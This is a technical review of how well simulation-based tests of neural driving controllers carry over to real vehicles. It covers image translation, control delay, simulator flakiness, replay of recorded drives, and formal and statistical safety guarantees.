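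Stocco and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that simulated data can stand in for real data, because its simulated-looking images were translations of real photographs. They came from the real car's positions and could retain details, such as a crease in the mat, that the simulator would never render. The experiment shows that translation often preserved the information the networks needed to steer, but not that the simulator's own images would have produced the same errors.

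Averaging steering errors over a whole drive can also hide the errors that precede a failure. When the researchers averaged over complete simulated laps, as Haq and colleagues had done, they missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's 18. Using only the three seconds before each failure reduced the misses to 2 for Autumn and 0 for Chauffeur.

### Steering a real vehicle through translated images

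Zhang and colleagues trained a robot in a simulated office to find and approach chairs, then used a translator to make its real camera images look simulated. A new building needs only a new translator, typically trained on about 2,000 images, while the steering network stays the same.

Their main concern was flicker. Translators shrink an image internally by some factor K before redrawing it. If K is 4, moving the input by four pixels simply moves the output by four pixels, but moving it by one, two or three can change the output's appearance. Textures and outlines may therefore flicker as the robot moves. The researchers added a shift loss, which for the simulated side is

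L_shift = average of ‖shift(G_sim(r)) − G_sim(shift(r))‖².

It is zero if shifting the image before translation gives the same result as shifting it afterwards.

In the real office, the robot succeeded in none of its runs without translation, 60% with CycleGAN and all of them with the shift loss added. The paper does not give the number of runs. In a larger test in the CARLA simulator, networks trained in one kind of weather had to drive in heavy rain. On 25 full navigation routes for each of three training conditions, the success rate was 0% without translation, 21% with CycleGAN and 45% with the shift loss. On straight routes, the two translators did about equally well, at 93% and 91%.

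Bewley and colleagues tested several approaches with a full-size car on a 250-metre private road in the UK, at 10 km/h. All the learned controllers got their steering examples from a simulator. They measured steering errors on recordings, using a scale where 1 is full lock, and counted how often a safety driver had to intervene.

| Method | Steering error on real recordings | Distance per intervention |
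|---|---|---|
| Always drive straight | 0.019 | 23 m |
| Simulator-trained network, no translation | 0.265 | 9 m |
| Real images translated to look simulated | 0.261 | 10 m |
| Network trained on simulated images translated to look real | 0.059 | 28 m |
| Network trained to extract similar features from both kinds of image | 0.032 | 15 m |
| Translation and steering learned together | 0.081 | No intervention in 3 km |

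Translating the camera images barely helped, and the car did worse than if it had never steered. The successful method uses a shared compact code for real and simulated images. One encoder computes the code from real images and another from simulated ones. Decoders learn to redraw images from the code, while a controller learns to steer from it. On the road, the car uses only the real-image encoder and the controller, so errors in redrawing images cannot affect the steering. Training the steering and the translation together also helps the code retain the information needed for driving.

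An engineer who chose a method by its error on the recordings would have chosen the wrong one. Driving straight had the lowest average error because the road was mostly straight, while the only method that completed the course had a higher error than three of the others. Giving equal weight to gentle and sharp steering still did not rank the successful method first. The unsuccessful methods each drove only one lap, so their exact distances are uncertain, but the difference between about 9 interventions in 250 metres and none in 3 kilometres is far too large to be due to chance.

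The researchers also tested the car on quiet streets in Cambridge, where it could typically follow its lane only if the translation was correct. They could check the translation by using the decoder to redraw the camera's view in the simulator's style. When the decoder redrew a parked car as part of the footpath, the safety driver had to take over.

### When the translator causes the failure

When a car leaves the road in a test with translated images, the fault may lie with the translator rather than the steering network. If the translated image shows a bend where the simulated road is straight, even a perfect network would fail. Baresi and colleagues found 600 failures in 108 simulated runs with translated images, using four steering networks and nine conditions. They describe this as 20 times more failures than in the simulator's own conditions, but do not adjust for the number of runs.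 The totals by method suggest that the translators caused some of the failures.

| Method | Close to training conditions | Moderately different | Very different | Total | Images rejected by the road check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 | 48% |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 | Under 1% |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 | 12% |

More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, which people rated the least realistic method and which most often changed the road. Another 34 failures came from the other two methods in sunny, summer and afternoon scenes. These scenes should have been easy because they were close to the networks' training images, so artefacts are a plausible cause.

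The researchers answer this objection mainly with a road check. A segmentation network marks the road in the original and translated images, and the software rejects the translation if the two areas score below 0.9 for similarity. To test the check, the researchers asked people whether pairs of images showed the same road. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 of the 108 pairs. They judged that the road had changed in 23 of those, and the check had wrongly accepted three (13%). The published error rate is 3% because it divides those three mistakes by all 87 pairs.

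Neither the software nor the participants would reliably detect the four-pixel shift. If the score is the area shared by both roads divided by the total area they cover, a road 100 pixels wide that moves by four pixels scores 96/104, or 0.92, and passes. The participants judged the road's shape and the direction of its bends, which the shift doesn't change. The shift loss doesn't help either, because a translator that moves every image by the same amount is consistent from frame to frame. A better check for lane keeping would measure how far the lane's centre moved left (negative) or right (positive) in each image and average this over many frames.

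A check can also miss a change within a category. In CARLA, Baresi and colleagues tested InterFuser, a driving network that uses three cameras and LiDAR, and found 25 red-light violations and 3 collisions that had not occurred with the original images. Their check confirmed that the traffic lights were still in the right place, but a light that the translator had turned from red to green could pass because it would still be a traffic light. Driving through it would then be the correct response to the image.

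Retraining the four steering networks with the translated images still reduced failures in the simulator's own conditions by 35% on average. However, images can help a network learn even if some of the failures they cause are spurious.

Physical replay avoids the translator. If a controller fails in a translated evening scene, testers could drive the real car on a matching road in the evening, using its ordinary camera images. If the car fails in the same way, the translator did not create the problem. If it passes, the translator, the simulator or a difference in conditions could explain the simulated failure. Baresi and colleagues ran all their tests in simulators, so none of their 600 failures has been replayed on a real car.

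### The time each image takes

A diffusion model needs many steps to produce one image. Baresi and colleagues measured between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, and paused the simulator while the model generated each one. A test that normally took 15.7 minutes took between 53 and 77 minutes. Instruction editing was the fastest per image but had the longest tests, because the software had to replace so many rejected images.

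A real car can't be paused while it waits for an image. At its top speed of 1.4 metres per second, the Donkey Car would travel about 3 metres during a 2.2-second wait, more than a quarter of its 11-metre track.

The researchers reduced the delay by training a CycleGAN to imitate the diffusion model. They trained a separate one for each combination of method and condition, using 2,000 pairs of original and translated images. The CycleGAN took 12.3 milliseconds per image and lengthened the whole test by only 2%. It also always gives the same output for the same image, which reduces flicker. But it redraws the whole image, including the road that inpainting had left untouched, so it can bring back the shifts that inpainting avoids. The human study covered only the diffusion model's images.

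The 2% figure partly reflects a slow simulator, which took 471 milliseconds per step even without translation. At the Donkey Car's 21 images per second, 12.3 milliseconds would take up about a quarter of the time between images. The fast translator took 82 milliseconds for InterFuser's three larger images, too long to keep up with that rate. Zhang and colleagues' robot translated images on a small onboard computer and completed 13 control cycles per second, enough to approach a chair indoors. A car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 77 centimetres in each cycle.

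## Delay, timing and vehicle dynamics

A real controller steers late even without image translation. The network's latest image shows where the vehicle was a moment ago, and the vehicle keeps moving until the wheels respond. At its top speed of 1.4 metres per second, the Donkey Car travels 7 centimetres during a 50-millisecond delay. Many simulators leave out most of the delay, so a car that weaves on a real track may drive smoothly in simulation.

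### From light to steering

Sandha, Garcia and colleagues measured part of this delay on Amazon's DeepRacer car in *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays* (2020). The car's network took 15 to 20 milliseconds per image on its graphics processor and up to 34 milliseconds on its main processor. The figure for inference (running the network) in this table comes from their measurements, and the others are assumptions for a small car.

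| Stage | What takes the time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The sensor collects light for 20 ms, so the average light is already 10 ms old at the end | 10 ms |
| Readout | The sensor reads its rows in turn, and the middle row waits for the rest | 10 ms |
| Transfer | The image travels to the computer, which unpacks and shrinks it | 10 ms |
| Inference | The network computes a command | 20 ms |
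| Command | The command travels to the motor controller | 5 ms |
| Servo | A small motor turns the front wheels | 40 ms |

These stages add up to 95 milliseconds. At 30 images per second, each command also stays in effect for 33 milliseconds until the next one replaces it, which adds about 17 milliseconds of delay on average. The car therefore travels about 16 centimetres between the light and the response.

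The delay also varies. With the DeepRacer's camera set to 30 images per second, the interval between images ranged from 20 to 45 milliseconds. On an Intel accelerator, Sandha's team found that a small network's inference time rose from about 2 to 16 milliseconds when other networks shared the chip.

A simulator in synchronous mode renders an image, pauses its clock until the controller returns a command, then applies the command and advances by a fixed step. The simulated car therefore does not move while the controller computes, however long that takes. Exposure and readout also take no time, because the renderer draws a single instant, and the servo responds immediately unless the simulator models its lag.

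If the simulator runs without waiting for the controller, some delay returns, but its length depends on the test computer instead of the vehicle's. A better method is to keep the simulator waiting and hold each command in a queue for as long as the delay on the real vehicle. With 50-millisecond steps, a 95-millisecond delay is about two steps.

### How delay makes a car weave

Let e be the car's distance from the centreline in metres, ψ its heading error in radians and v its speed. Suppose the controller turns the car back at a rate that depends on both errors, but acts on values that are τ seconds old. For small angles,

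de/dt = vψ

dψ/dt = −[k₁e(t − τ) + k₂ψ(t − τ)].

The gains k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the controller reacts. With k₁v = 4, k₂ = 2.8 and no delay, a car that starts parallel to the line returns to it with an overshoot of only about 5%.

To find the largest tolerable delay, imagine the car weaving steadily at ω radians per second and follow the weave once around the loop, from error to steering to new error. The loop multiplies its size by

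√(k₂²ω² + (k₁v)²) / ω².

The weave sustains itself if it comes back at the same size and exactly in step. It comes back at the same size when ω⁴ = k₂²ω² + (k₁v)², which gives ω = 3.09. Without delay, it is then out of step by

arctan(k₂ω / k₁v) = arctan(2.16) = 1.14 radians, or 65°.

This angle is the phase margin. A delay of τ uses up ωτ radians of it, so the largest tolerable delay is

1.14 / 3.09 ≈ 0.37 seconds.

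At that delay, the car weaves once every 2 seconds, or every 2.9 metres, and never settles. A longer delay makes the weave grow. A delay of 0.2 seconds already uses 35° of the 65°, so the car overshoots further and takes longer to settle.

The limit falls as speed rises, by an amount that depends on what the controller commands. If k₁ and k₂ stay the same, doubling the speed doubles only k₁v. But a steering network normally outputs a wheel angle, and at twice the speed the same angle turns the car twice as fast, so k₁ and k₂ double as well.

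| | 1.4 m/s | 2.8 m/s, same gains | 2.8 m/s, same wheel angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁v | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| k₂ | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Phase margin | 65° | 51° | 65° |
| Largest delay | 0.37 s | 0.25 s | 0.18 s |
| Distance travelled in that time | 0.52 m | 0.70 m | 0.52 m |

For a controller that commands wheel angles, the limit is therefore a fixed distance, about half a metre in this example. A network that works with a slow computer at walking pace may fail with the same computer when the car speeds up.

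Real steering also has limits. A car whose tightest turn has a radius of 1 metre cannot turn faster than 1.4 radians per second at 1.4 metres per second. In the example, correcting a heading error of 29° requires that maximum rate. Once the wheels reach their stops, larger errors do not make the car turn faster, so a growing weave can level off at a constant width if the lane is wide enough. The same limit prevents a car that has entered a bend too late from compensating with a sharper turn. A slow servo adds further delay when the car needs a large correction.

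The 0.37-second figure applies to a constant delay. A changing delay can destabilise a loop that would be stable at every fixed delay in the same range, so an average delay within that range does not guarantee stability.

### Slowing down the network on a real car

Sandha and colleagues tested the effect by adding delay to a real DeepRacer. They trained networks in a simulator that varied the inference delay between 10 and 120 milliseconds. Some networks received only the camera image, while others also received the measured delay and the interval between images. They then tested three networks of each type in the car on a track with a 7.3-metre centreline, fixing the inference delay at one of three values.

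| Network's input | 20 ms | 60 ms | 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 20 of 24 laps | 11 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Image and measured timing | 20 of 24 laps | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The image-only networks' drop from 20 laps to 7 is far too large to be chance if the runs were independent. The benefit of measuring the delay is less certain. The six-lap difference at each of the two longer delays would arise by chance about one time in seven, and the combined difference about one time in 40. The runs came from only three networks of each type, so the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest.

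Most of the image-only runs failed with an inference delay of 100 milliseconds, well below the limits calculated for the simple steering rule. The camera and servo added further delay, and the track had bends. A delay short enough for stable driving on a straight line can therefore still make a car miss a turn.

In the simulator, the networks' scores also fell as the delay grew, and the networks given the timing again did better. Once the simulator included the delay, it correctly predicted the direction of both physical results.

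### Perfect in simulation, poor on the track

*DeepRacer* (Balaji, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) describes the car's original transfer tests. The team matched the simulated camera's height, angle, field of view and rate of 15 images per second to those of the real camera. They measured the real car's steering angles and speeds at different settings, and made sure the simulator applied one action per image. They tested each network six times in each of five conditions: two speeds, bright sunlight, no barriers around the track, and a different track made of tape.

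| Highest speed in training | Average progress in simulation | Real track, 0.5 m/s | Real track, 1 m/s | All five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 m/s | 100% | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 30 |
| 1 m/s (three networks) | 99.7% to 100% | 5 of 6 each | 3 of 6 each | 12 to 16 of 30 |
| 1.67 m/s | 91% | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 23 of 30 |
| 2.33 m/s | 58% | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 24 of 30 |

The network with the worst simulated score drove best on the real tracks. Its simulated test was probably harder, because a car moves 16 centimetres between images at 2.33 metres per second but only 2 centimetres at 0.33. An engineer who ranked the networks by simulated success without matching the speeds would have chosen the wrong one.

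Across 17 versions of the controller, the real car completed 85 of 102 trials at 0.5 metres per second and 62 of 102 at 1 metre per second. This drop is consistent with an effect of delay, but motion blur and tyre slip also increase with speed. In another of the team's experiments, the real car took about 20 seconds per lap and the simulated one about 35, so the comparison did not separate the sim-to-real gap from the effect of a large difference in speed.

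### Randomising or measuring the dynamics

Engineers deal with an inaccurate motion model in two main ways. With dynamics randomisation, they draw new values for friction, motor strength, delay and other properties in each training run, so the network learns to drive many slightly different cars. With system identification, they measure the real car and adjust the simulator to match it.

Randomisation can help a great deal. In a robot-arm experiment by Peng and colleagues, cited by Sandha and colleagues, the real arm succeeded 89% of the time with randomised delays in training and 29% without. But a network that has no information about which car it is driving has to compromise between them. Random delays also make learning harder, because the same action in the same situation leads to different results. Chu, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Miniature Autonomous Car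 Racing*, also warn that randomisation can have undesirable outcomes. Balaji and colleagues found that random errors of up to 10% in steering and throttle did not help on their own, but did help when the car also trained in both directions around the track.

A network may need some delay in training to learn that delay matters. *Cloud-Edge Training Architecture for Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a network that received its previous five actions as input so that it could allow for delayed effects. The network learned to ignore these inputs because the simulator had no delay. The developers then added a one-step delay, so that the network needed this information.

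System identification might start with a sudden steering command. The time before the car begins to turn gives the delay, the time it takes to reach a steady turn gives the servo's lag, and the final turning rate gives the steering strength. The engineer can then choose the simulator settings θ that minimise

Σ ‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t; θ)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the real and simulated positions.

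The measurements take track time and may become outdated as the battery drains or the floor changes. Different faults can also look alike, since a weak motor and a high-friction floor both slow the car. No setting can correct a model of the wrong form. For example, a simulator with one steering scale cannot reproduce the uneven left and right turns of the car that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, develop a related approach that corrects, or "grounds", the simulator.

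Randomisation during training cannot be used to test a finished controller, because retraining would produce a different controller. An engineer can instead measure the vehicle's delay and friction, then rerun each simulated failure across the range of values consistent with the measurements. A failure that does not occur at any realistic delay is probably spurious.

### What a replay repeats

The result of a replay depends on which part of the original run the tester repeats.

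| What the tester repeats | What can differ | What a mismatch may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded commands | The vehicle's motion | Errors in the model of the motors, steering or tyres |
| The starting state, with the controller active | Images, commands and motion | An error anywhere in the loop |
| The movements of other road users, with the controller active | All of these, and the timing of the encounter | An error anywhere in the loop, or a mistimed encounter |

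Replaying commands leaves out the network, so errors in the motion build up uncorrected. If a simulated car turns 2% too sharply in a 90° bend, it leaves the bend 1.8° off course and drifts 3 centimetres sideways for every metre it drives. If the network caused the failure, the replay cannot show whether the network would make the same mistake with a real camera.

Other road users can start moving at a set time or when the vehicle passes a set point. With a timed start, a vehicle that pulls away half a second late meets a pedestrian in the wrong place. A position trigger removes that error, but the vehicle can still meet the pedestrian in the wrong place if its speed differs after the trigger. The manual start at GoMentum also added the operator's reaction time.

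A small timing error can also change the controller's decision. Suppose a car is 20 metres from a crossing and travelling at 10 metres per second, so it will arrive in 2 seconds. It brakes unless the pedestrian will be clear at least 0.5 seconds before it arrives. If the pedestrian will be clear in 1.4 seconds, the car drives on. If the pedestrian starts 0.2 seconds later, they will be clear in 1.6 seconds, and the car brakes. The car's manoeuvre then differs between the two runs, so the difference in ρ is a poor measure of the simulator's accuracy.

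### A car that reacted a second too early

In *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving* (2019), Wagner, Groh and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich and BMW found such a change when they replayed a real drive in simulation. They had recorded a prototype with cameras, radar and LiDAR driving itself at 100 km/h when another car cut in from the left and braked. In the simulation, the other car followed its recorded path while the same driving software controlled the prototype.

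The prototype braked on the road, but in simulation it reacted about a second earlier and started to change lanes. The real sensors had placed the other car about 1.4 metres too far away, but at 100 km/h that error accounts for only 0.05 seconds of the difference.

The researchers traced most of the difference to a delay in the sensors' estimates of the other car's speed and heading. To prepare the simulation, they had fitted smooth curves to the other car's recorded positions and computed its speed from them, which removed the delay. The simulated prototype therefore detected the braking sooner than the real one could. The simulation understated the accident risk, which by the researchers' measure was more than ten times higher in the real drive than in the simulated ones.

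This error was consistent, not random, since it appeared with both the prototype's own sensor data and precise satellite positions. Repeating the simulation would not have revealed it. The researchers also simulated 300 variations of the manoeuvre without correcting the delay, and the results clustered around the original simulation. These variations share the error that made the first simulation wrong, although the researchers regard such variations as useful additional test kilometres. The study is based on a single recorded manoeuvre.

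### Identical inputs, different outcomes

Some simulators give different results for identical inputs. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reports tests that repeated six encounters in CARLA 1,000 times each. The simulator ran in synchronous mode with fixed steps of 0.05 seconds, and the cars and pedestrians followed set routes with no learned controller. The table gives the standard deviation of position at the worst moment for the four encounters that involved cars.

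| Encounter | All results | Before any collision, processors at most 75% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Under 0.001 cm |

A likely cause is that a busy computer runs the simulator's parallel tasks in a different order each time. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation but did not remove it. This matters for falsification because engineers often run many simulations at once to speed up the search. About five seconds after the collision with the pedestrian, even the car that was not involved began to vary between runs. Chance and colleagues recommend ending a test at the first collision.

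They accept a standard deviation of up to 1 centimetre, but a simulator can meet this limit and still make rare, larger errors. In their early trials, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by about 10 centimetres or more. If those three runs were off by 10 centimetres in the same direction, the standard deviation would be only 0.55 centimetres, and the simulator would pass. An engineer who repeated the test 100 times would have a 74% chance of seeing none of these errors.

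With a driving system in the loop, small differences can grow into different verdicts. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated randomly generated tests in five set-ups that used CARLA or another simulator, BeamNG. They call a test "hard flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and measure "soft" flakiness as the difference between the highest and lowest scores, which corresponds to

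largest ρ − smallest ρ.

Between 1% and 74% of tests were hard flaky, depending on the set-up and the requirement. The set-up that tested only lane keeping had the lowest rate. In one CARLA test, the car hit a bicycle in one run and avoided it in another. In a second test, it drove normally in one run but left the road and crashed into a building in another.

When Amini and colleagues ran each test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs. Repeated runs are more likely to reveal a rare failure. For example, a test that fails 10% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

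Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which about a third of CARLA driving scenarios were potentially flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of a small rover whose results vary because of the computing infrastructure.

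Some researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), for example, discarded 1% to 5% of its tests. This may remove the cases closest to the boundary between passing and failing, where small physical differences matter most. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses running tests in two simulators and trusting results more when the simulators agree. This can expose an error in one simulator, but if both pause while the controller computes, they leave out a delay that a real vehicle would have and can agree on a wrong result.

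### When to stage a simulated failure

Before testing a simulated failure on the track, an engineer should set the simulator to fixed time steps, fixed random seeds and the vehicle's measured delay, and run nothing else on the computer. If the pass/fail result often changes across a few runs with identical inputs, the engineer should fix the simulator before the track test.

The engineer should then run the test 20 more times, each time varying the starting position, speed, delay and trigger time by as much as they vary on the track. Whether the failure is worth staging depends on how many physical runs the team can afford. If the real vehicle fails with probability p in each run, n runs have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure when

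p ≥ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives a simulated failure rate of 95% for one physical run, 63% for three and 45% for five. For three physical runs, a good rule is to stage the failure if it occurs in at least 17 of the 20 simulated runs. That result is strong evidence that the simulated failure rate is above 63%. If the vehicle then passes all three runs, the simulator has probably overstated the risk.

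A failure that occurs in only 4 of the 20 runs may still be dangerous, but if the true rate is 20%, the team would need 14 physical runs for the same chance of seeing it. Twenty simulated repeats could also take more than four hours on one computer, since the CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each.

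## Carrying a safety guarantee from the model to the vehicle

Finding no failures in simulation does not prove that a controller is safe, so some engineers try to prove that no drive within a stated range of conditions can fail. Such a proof applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle. When researchers at the University of Pennsylvania put verified neural controllers on a real racing car, two of the controllers crashed in 18 of 20 runs.

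### What a proof assumes

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describe a vehicle with a perception network by three equations:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ

uₖ = h(yₖ).

Here xₖ is the vehicle's state at step k, such as its position, heading and speed. The network should estimate g(xₖ), for example the cross-track error, but its output yₖ contains an error vₖ. The controller h turns the estimate into a command uₖ, and f gives the resulting motion.

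A typical proof shows that if the vehicle starts anywhere in a set X₀ and the network's error never exceeds a bound b, the vehicle stays safe for T steps. Verification tools often use reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the vehicle could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the proof is complete.

The result applies to a real vehicle only if four premises hold:

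- The vehicle moves as f predicts, or within an error that the proof allows.
- The network's error on real sensor data stays within b.
- The vehicle starts in X₀.
- The operating conditions, such as the width of the lane and the behaviour of other traffic, match the model throughout the drive.

Statistical guarantees from simulation have similar limits. With the *SAVER* toolbox (Sivaramakrishnan, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2024), 12,510 random samples without a violation are enough to show, with 99.9% confidence, that a requirement holds at least 99.9% of the time. But those samples come from a simulator that the user supplies.

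A premise of a safety guarantee can fail even before anyone builds a vehicle. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a simulated highway car would never collide with cars ahead or behind in a single lane. In doing so, they found inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator meant to implement it.

### A verified racing car that hit the wall

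In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified controllers for an F1TENTH car driving along a hallway with a right-angled turn. The car used LiDAR, so the results are not evidence about camera-based controllers. A small neural network turned 21 laser distances into a steering angle ten times a second. At constant throttle, the car reached about 2.4 metres per second.

The researchers fitted the motion model to the real car and assumed that its tyres did not slip sideways. They used the car's position and the shape of the hallway to calculate the laser distances. For example, if a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle a from the perpendicular, the reading is d / cos a.

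The safety requirement was that the car never come within 0.3 metres of a wall during a 7-second drive, which was long enough to take the turn and reach roughly the middle of the next hallway. The proof had to cover every starting position in a range 20 centimetres wide.

The researchers' Verisig tool verified seven of the 12 controllers. The tool ran out of time on four and crashed on one, so it did not determine whether those five were safe. Each controller then drove the real car ten times in the unchanged hallway and ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered. The table groups the controllers by the reinforcement learning algorithm that trained them, DDPG or its more stable successor TD3.

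| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 DDPG, verified | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 DDPG, not verified | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 TD3, verified | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 TD3, not verified | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The proof rules out crashes, but the verified controllers crashed in 23 of 70 runs in the unchanged hallway and in 6 of 70 even with the surfaces covered. They may have broken the requirement more often, because a run counted as safe even if the car came within 0.3 metres of a wall without touching it.

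Ivanov and colleagues attribute the failures to the LiDAR. When a laser ray bounced off a shiny surface, the sensor registered open space where there was a wall. To test this explanation, they removed five rays near the turn in simulation and repeated the drives with four of the controllers. The controllers drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of the simulated drives, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten runs in the real, unchanged hallway. The similar results support the explanation, although the researchers had modelled the missing rays on a scan from a real crash.

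They also conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces were covered. The comparison between controllers doesn't support this, since the verified ones were safe in 91% of those runs and the others in 90%. In the unchanged hallway, the training algorithm predicted safety better than verification did. TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs there, and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60.

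The difficulty of verifying a controller was another warning sign. Verisig divided the starting range into strips and used narrower ones when it could not complete a proof. The verified TD3 controllers needed strips 0.5 centimetres wide, while the two verified DDPG controllers needed 0.2-centimetre strips. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a controller needing narrow strips may be more sensitive to input errors.

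### How much safety margin carries over

A proof can allow for differences between the model and the vehicle if engineers know how large they are. Suppose the real and simulated cross-track errors never differ by more than δ during a matching run. Then at every moment

|e_real(t)| ≤ |e_sim(t)| + δ.

The largest real error is therefore at most δ greater than the largest simulated one. Since the robustness value ρ is the permitted error minus the largest actual error,

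ρ_real ≥ ρ_sim − δ.

If the simulated and real margins differ by at most δ and ρ_sim is greater than δ, the real car also passes. If the difference stays within δ with probability 1 − α, a proof that every simulated drive has a margin above δ would guarantee that each real drive passes with at least that probability. If only 99% of simulated drives had that margin and the difference was within δ in 95% of matched pairs, the guarantee for the real car would fall to 94%.

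*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) develops this argument for systems whose behaviour is partly random. It measures the distance between matched runs because comparing the overall distributions can mislead. Suppose a real car and its simulated copy each pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but choose independently. Their distributions are identical, yet in half of the matched runs the two cars pass on opposite sides.

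The argument also requires that ρ change by no more than the distance between the two runs. This is true for lane keeping if the distance is the largest difference in cross-track error at the same moment. It is not always true for the Skorokhod distance used in the pedestrian tests, which allows a shift in time. If the two paths are δ apart by that measure, the real car could be δ metres from its simulated position and also δ seconds late. A pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second would have moved another δ metres by then, so ρ could change by as much as 2δ.

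### Nineteen runs for a 95% bound

Engineers can estimate δ by driving n matched pairs of runs and measuring the distance between the two runs in each pair. Conformal prediction turns these measurements into a bound on the distance in the next pair. It requires the old and new pairs to be exchangeable, meaning any order of the results is equally likely. Independent pairs drawn at random from the same conditions meet this requirement.

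If there are no ties, the new distance is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 distances. It is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1), so the largest of the n measured distances is a valid bound with probability n/(n + 1). More generally, the engineer sorts the measured distances from smallest to largest and sets δ to number

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If k is greater than n, there is no finite bound. A finite bound therefore needs

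n/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

A 95% bound needs at least 19 runs. With exactly 19, δ is the largest measured distance, so one bad run determines the bound. With 39 runs, δ is the second largest distance. A 99% bound needs at least 99 runs.

The 95% applies to one new run and is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineer could have driven. About 38% of those sets give a bound that covers less than 95% of future runs. To be 95% confident that the largest measured distance covers at least 95% of future runs, the engineer needs 59 runs. The chance that every new run stays within the bound also falls as the number of new runs grows. For the next 19 runs it is only 50%, because the largest of 38 exchangeable distances is equally likely to fall in the first 19 or the last 19.

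The four pedestrian tests that Fremont and colleagues logged had Skorokhod distances from 5.05 to 10.88. Four runs can support at most 80% confidence, with δ = 10.88. The largest simulated ρ among the seven selected cases was 3.45, so none of the simulated passes guarantees a pass on the real vehicle. Accepting a lower confidence would not help, because even the smallest distance exceeds 3.45.

The 80% figure is also too high. Two of the four runs repeated the same predicted failure, so the four were not a random sample of future drives. Averaging each distance over five simulations probably hid some larger distances.

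*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) shows mathematically that a large sim-to-real gap, δ, or a small simulated margin can increase the amount of data needed to certify a controller. Improving the simulator would reduce δ, and a more cautious controller could increase the simulated margin. The paper tests its method on simulated benchmarks.

### Measuring the gap one step at a time

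Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured how much a real robot's motion differed from a simple model's prediction over a single control step. They did this on small wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a remotely operated laboratory at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged robot. Both systems had direct access to the robot's true state, so neither experiment tested a camera or a perception network.

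The researchers sent each robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its state after one step with the model's prediction. The largest difference in the first 600 Robotarium measurements was 0.198, in a unit that combines position and heading. They calculated, with 95% confidence, that the difference would be no larger than this in at least 99.5% of such steps. A set of 2,400 measurements agreed with this. For the four-legged robot, 100 measurements gave a bound that covers at least 97% of steps with the same confidence.

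They then added random errors of up to this size to every simulated step. They looked for controllers that would reach their goal without a collision in at least 99% of simulated scenarios, again with 95% confidence. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 real runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot, in randomly generated layouts and without further tuning.

These physical results are encouraging, but the bound is not guaranteed to hold for a whole run. A simulated scenario could last 200 steps. If each step independently has a 99.5% chance of staying within the bound, the chance that all 200 do is only 37%. But an occasional larger error may be harmless, because the controller can correct it on the next step.

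The researchers also drew each simulated error at random, so errors to the left and right tended to cancel. A real robot that always pulls slightly to the left could keep every error within the bound and still drift much further than the simulated one. A proof that assumed the worst possible error at each step would cover this case, but it would need a larger safety margin.

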